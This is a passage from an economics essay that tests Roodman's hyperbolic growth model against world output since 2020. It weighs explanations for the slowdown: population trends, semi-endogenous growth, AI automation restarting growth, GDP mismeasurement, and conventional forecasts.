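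Growth since then supports that choice, because it counts against a hyperbolic model that starts at 7 percent. But it is a poor test of the adjusted model, which starts from actual growth. Starting from 3.5 percent in 2020, the equation without shocks gives 3.9 percent in 2025 and does not reach 5 percent until the mid-2030s. Actual growth in 2025 was 3.5 percent, and a gap of 0.4 points is well within normal variation, so it hardly counts against the adjusted model.

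Another reading of the slowdown is that growth has already peaked. *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (Vinding 2021) makes the general case. Vinding has also argued that the model's recent errors look small only because a few decades are a tiny part of 12,000 years. GWP has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BCE, nearly four of those doublings came after 1950, and the model has overpredicted growth through roughly the last two. He thinks a growth curve that peaks around 1960 and then falls would fit better, and that we should expect such a peak if useful innovations become harder to find.

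The growth record since 2020 also fits this view, but it cannot show that the peak is permanent. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended with bursts of innovation.

### More output no longer means more people

Davidson attributes the slowdown to a change in population growth. In this account, for most of history new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke around 1880 in the richest countries, because families began to have fewer children as incomes rose. If the loop caused the acceleration, growth should have stopped accelerating soon afterwards. Growth in income per person in those countries has indeed been roughly constant since about 1900.

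Semi-endogenous growth models, in which research improves technology but with diminishing returns, can account for both periods. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write the key relationship as

growth rate of technology ∝ Iᵏ / Aᵠ

where A is the level of technology and I is the effort that goes into research. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and k measures how much extra effort helps. (They write λ instead of k.) For technology to grow steadily, research effort has to keep growing, and technology then grows at k/φ times the growth rate of effort. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of about 0.32 for this ratio in the United States. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by about 1.3 percent.

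The same model gives a condition for hyperbolic growth:

k/φ + β > 1

β measures how strongly output responds to all the inputs that people can increase by reinvesting output. Today these are mainly machines, buildings and other capital, for which a typical value of β is about 0.3. β + k/φ is then 0.62, and growth does not accelerate. When more food also meant more workers, β was much higher. It only had to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate, if the modern American estimate of k/φ also holds for the distant past, which is far from certain.

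GWP is the only variable in Roodman's equation, so the equation stays the same when the link between income and births reverses. Davidson concedes that Roodman's larger model, which has several inputs, can produce hyperbolic growth even with a constant population. But this requires more extreme parameter values, which are hard to reconcile with the steady growth of the past century.

World population has clearly left its hyperbolic path. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) finds that a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in 2030 fits population well from 1700 to 2000, but that population has since fallen below it. He predicts a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. The date of the peak is much less certain than the slowdown, because it depends on the curve he chose to avoid infinity. Population was already 8.06 billion in 2023 and still growing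 by nearly 1 percent a year.

The population argument is probably the best explanation of why the model overpredicts growth, but the evidence for it comes mostly from the whole period since 1900. Six more years of growth near 3.5 percent add little to that evidence, since any theory that implies steady growth would have predicted them equally well. Semi-endogenous models also imply that growth will eventually slow as the number of researchers grows more slowly. Such a gradual decline would be hard to detect in six years that include a pandemic.

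### AI could restart the loop

The main reply to the population argument is that AI systems could replace the missing people. If AI can do the work of researchers and other workers, higher output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas and more output. In the condition above, β would rise toward 1 because labor would become something people can build. The sum would then be about 1.3, enough for hyperbolic growth. On this view, growth data from before AI automates a large share of work cannot show whether growth would explode afterwards.

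*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimates how much automation this might take. It reports simulations from GATE, an economic model in which investment in chips and software lets AI perform a growing share of tasks. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks, but exceeding 30 percent takes 50 to 70 percent automation. Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation can go, and workers who cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth was still 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation.

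GATE's near-term results also look too high. Its default forecast for 2027 is 23 percent growth, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The IMF forecasts 3.4 percent. GATE also puts the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 50 times the $500 billion commitment to the Stargate data center project. Potlogea and Ho do not know why the gap is so large. They conclude that it is unreasonable either to dismiss explosive growth confidently or to be nearly certain of it. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly give roughly even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100.

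Davidson accepts that AI could restart the loop, but argues that Roodman's model is useless for predicting when that would happen. The model measures how strongly the loop raised growth while it was working, and its forecast assumes that the loop is working now. If the loop stopped in the late 19th century and will resume only with advanced AI, predicting when it will resume requires a forecast of when that AI will arrive, and the model's median explosion year of 2047 contains no information about that.

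The new loop might also run at a different speed. Davidson notes that AI systems can be copied, that running one may take more or fewer resources than supporting a person, and that people may refuse to hand some tasks over to them. There is no particular reason to expect a scale effect of 0.55, estimated from the growth of human societies, to apply to an economy run largely by machines.

The AI reply therefore supports the possibility of explosive growth, but not the model's dates. The reply also becomes easier to test as AI improves. If AI could perform a third of all economically useful tasks and world growth were still around 3 percent several years later, that would be substantial evidence against models like GATE.

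### GDP may miss new and free goods

Perhaps growth has accelerated but the statistics do not show it. To measure real growth, statisticians must separate changes in prices from changes in what people get for their money, which is hard to do for new products. Smartphones had no price in 1990, so the usual price indexes miss most of the gain from their invention. Free services such as email add little to GDP directly, even if people value them highly.

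Davidson gave two answers when a reader raised this objection. First, the same problem affects estimates for the 1700s and 1800s, when many new products also appeared. A correction would help the model only if it raised recent growth more than earlier growth. Second, economists have tried to measure how much people would pay for free online services, and his impression was that the amounts are too small to affect growth much.

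The size of the gap makes his second answer more convincing. To match the median path, growth since 2019 would have had to average 7.6 percent a year, while measured growth averaged 2.9 percent. By 2025, the missing output would have to equal about 30 percent of measured GWP. Email, search engines and social media can help fill that gap only if their value has grown since 2019, because people already had them then.

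### Conventional forecasts of slower growth

Most economists who make long-run projections expect growth to slow. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, survey forecasts of growth in world output per person from 2025 to 2050. The forecasts average 1.87 percent a year and range from 1.04 to 2.72 percent. Even at the highest rate, output per person would only roughly double by 2050, whereas the median path of Roodman's model reaches infinity before then. Economists usually attribute the expected slowdown to aging populations, slower technological progress, weaker investment and little further improvement in education.

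Since 2019, world output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year at purchasing power parity. That is much closer to the forecasts in an older expert survey, which Davidson discusses, than to Roodman's median path. The survey's mean forecast was 2.1 percent a year for the period to 2100, and every expert thought it at least 90 percent likely that average growth would stay below 5 percent. But the experts were not asked about explosive growth, and they were shown data only from 1900 onward.

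Burgess, Langendorf and Moyer (2023), in *Multidecadal dynamics project slow 21st-century economic growth and income convergence*, offer a more direct alternative to Roodman's equation. They also fit a differential equation to past growth, but in theirs, growth in income per person rises and then falls as a region gets richer. They find that their equation could have predicted growth in the 2010s more accurately than the IMF's short-term forecasts did. That is a better recent record than Roodman's model has, but they built the equation knowing how the 2010s had turned out, and it was too optimistic about the poorest countries.

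A good record in normal times is limited evidence about what AI might do, because most conventional projections leave AI out. Liu and McKibbin include an AI scenario, in which annual growth in American labor productivity rises from 1.4 to 2.0 percent by 2030 and stays there until 2050. This raises average growth in American output per person from 1.38 to 1.80 percent a year. But they chose the size of the boost in advance, and their model has no way for AI to speed up its own development, so the model could not have produced explosive growth however capable AI became.
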